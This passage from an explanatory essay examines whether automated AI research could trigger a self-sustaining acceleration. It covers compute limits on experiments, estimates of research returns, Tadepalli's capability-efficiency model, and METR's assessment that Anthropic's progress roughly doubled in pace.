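Automated researchers could propose and program ideas much faster than people, but they would have to test them on the same chips. In the mid-1990s, properly testing one small change to a chess program could have occupied a Pentium for decades, so a team with 900 times as many programmers would have had the same problem. Experiments already take most of the computation used for AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that they took about 90 percent of it at OpenAI in 2024, while final training runs took the other 10 percent.

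To allow for this, we can split research effort into labor L and computation for experiments C:

I = L^s × C^(1 − s)

Here s is labor's share of research spending, if companies divide their budgets sensibly. With a fixed number of chips, doubling efficiency doubles L but multiplies I by only 2^s, so progress accelerates only if s × r is greater than 1. The same paper cites another estimate that researchers' pay has made up about a third of the cost of training models. If s is one-third, r has to exceed 3.

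Ho and Whitfill found that accounting for computation cuts the returns to research about threefold, to below 1. Their central estimates for three areas of AI would fall from 1.2–1.9 to roughly 0.4–0.6. The initial burst would shrink too. With Stockfish's λ and an s of one-third, a 900-fold increase in labor would make progress 2.4 times as fast instead of 14 times.

The main reply is that experiments need less computation as software improves. Suppose a useful experiment consists of training a model as good as GPT-2. If training becomes ten times more efficient, the same chips can run ten times as many experiments. C then effectively grows along with L, and the threshold goes back to r = 1. But suppose a useful experiment has to use 1 percent as much computation as the largest training run. A company could then run only 100 experiments with the computation used for that run, however efficient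 its software became.

The evidence doesn't clearly favor either case. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models to larger ones. But Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that some of the most valuable changes save much less computation in small tests than at full scale.

Automated researchers might also waste less computation by choosing experiments better and making fewer mistakes. The forecast *AI 2027* reports that AI researchers, when interviewed, thought a tenfold cut in computation would slow their progress by only 40 percent. The formula above gives almost the same slowdown, 45 percent, with Stockfish's λ and an s of one-third. The interviews are therefore compatible with a threefold cut in returns, even though they seem to suggest that computation hardly matters.

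How far labor can replace computation is still unknown. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it from changes in the relative prices of the two, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls their findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues conclude that the limited data rule out a software intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they must. An AI company could measure how well labor replaces computation by randomly assigning teams different amounts of each. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both.

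A fixed training budget could also be an obstacle. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only until they need more computation than is available for training. Research would then stop improving AI until the company bought more chips. The paper also offers a more hopeful interpretation of why gains in AI have depended on scale. Researchers may have found methods that suit large budgets because budgets were growing, and might find other methods if budgets stopped growing.

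Training time is another constraint, since the largest runs can take three months or more. Developers can keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but it is unclear how much they can gain that way.

### Capability and efficiency must both improve

The r = 1 threshold applies once AI can do every research task. Tadepalli models the period before that, when AI can do only some of them. In this model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computation. Progress accelerates by itself only if both improve fast enough.

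If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do limit research output. Suppose people still have to do a tenth of the tasks and AI does the rest instantly. If extra work on one task can't make up for too little on another, research output can be at most ten times what the people would produce alone. With the degree of substitution that Tadepalli assumes, the limit is about 370 times. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same computation over more tasks, and its AI workforce doesn't grow.

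The efficiency part of the condition is r for inference. Tadepalli pools four estimates to get efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold a year and compares this with research staff growth of about 2.4-fold. The resulting r is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete. By this estimate, each doubling of that length automates about 60 percent of the research work that previously only humans could do. A little under half of the increase in length came from better software rather than more computation. The capability returns are 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22, and they also need to exceed 1.

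Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from a range of plausible values. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of them. Only the efficiency return fell short in 37 percent, only the capability return in 7 percent, and both in 7 percent. Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges only span the published evidence.

The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is growing. Acceleration occurred in none of the simulations with efficiency growth in the slowest fifth, and in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. One of the four pooled estimates, which counts only gains that don't depend on scale, is just 9 percent a year. Using that estimate alone would put r at about 0.1.

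The model leaves out the computation needed for experiments. Dividing r by three to account for it would lower the central estimate from 1.07 to about 0.36, unless experiments also came to need less computation. The model also leaves out the possibility of an explosion driven by AI with better research judgment than any human, which would be a reason to expect faster progress.

### How close AI is to the threshold

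*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) asks whether current AI already improves research enough to sustain an acceleration. It measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and places Claude Opus 4.8 one point above Opus 4.7. The paper sets r at about 1 because efficiency and research effort, which includes computation for experiments as well as staff, have both roughly tripled each year.

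On these assumptions, doubling research effort doubles efficiency, which adds about 4.5 points of capability. For the process to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort again, so each point must raise it by about 15 percent.

Anthropic engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Opus 4.8 are 16 points apart, so the gain is about 9 percent a point. At that rate, 4.5 points raise research effort by about 48 percent instead of doubling it. The survey figure is probably too high, so the true increase may be smaller. But the gain per point seems to be rising, so an average since early 2025 could understate what the newest models add.

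Chan and colleagues, writing in the same month, agree that AI has not reached the threshold but think newer systems are approaching it. They report that AI completed 1 percent of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision in March 2026 and 26 percent in August. They calculate that if r is between 1.2 and 1.9, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation.

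That calculation assumes that r stays at this level and that no other bottleneck appears. It uses Ho and Whitfill's estimates before any deduction for computation. With the deduction, r is below 1 and the initial burst of progress fades. The tenfold figure is therefore best read as an estimate of what would happen if experiments did not limit progress.

An acceleration could also be temporary. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers a case in which AI can improve only some of the algorithms a company uses. If a training run spends half its computation on a step that AI can improve and half on one it can't, even reducing the first step's computation to zero only doubles overall efficiency. Clearing the backlog in integer programming had a similar effect. Progress might also be fast only on tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics.

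### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use.

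METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

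*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. If software supplied half of the earlier progress, as Forethought assumes, and computation kept contributing at the same pace, the pace of software progress must have tripled for the overall pace to double.

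Even so, the assessment can't show whether r is above 1. That threshold applies when staff and computation are held fixed, but Anthropic's spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year. A large surge of research labor could also cause a one-time doubling of the pace at almost any r. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is some evidence that computation doesn't strongly limit progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check this finding.

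Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company, in its public risk report in August, estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

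METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concludes from METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company seems to have already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

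A company could cross this threshold even if r is below 1. At an r of 0.5, it could double its pace by adding enough AI researchers, but its progress would then slow as improvements became harder to find, whereas at an r of 1.5, its progress would keep accelerating even if it added no more chips or staff. To tell these cases apart, outsiders would need repeated measurements of Anthropic's progress and yearly figures for its staff and the computation it uses for experiments.
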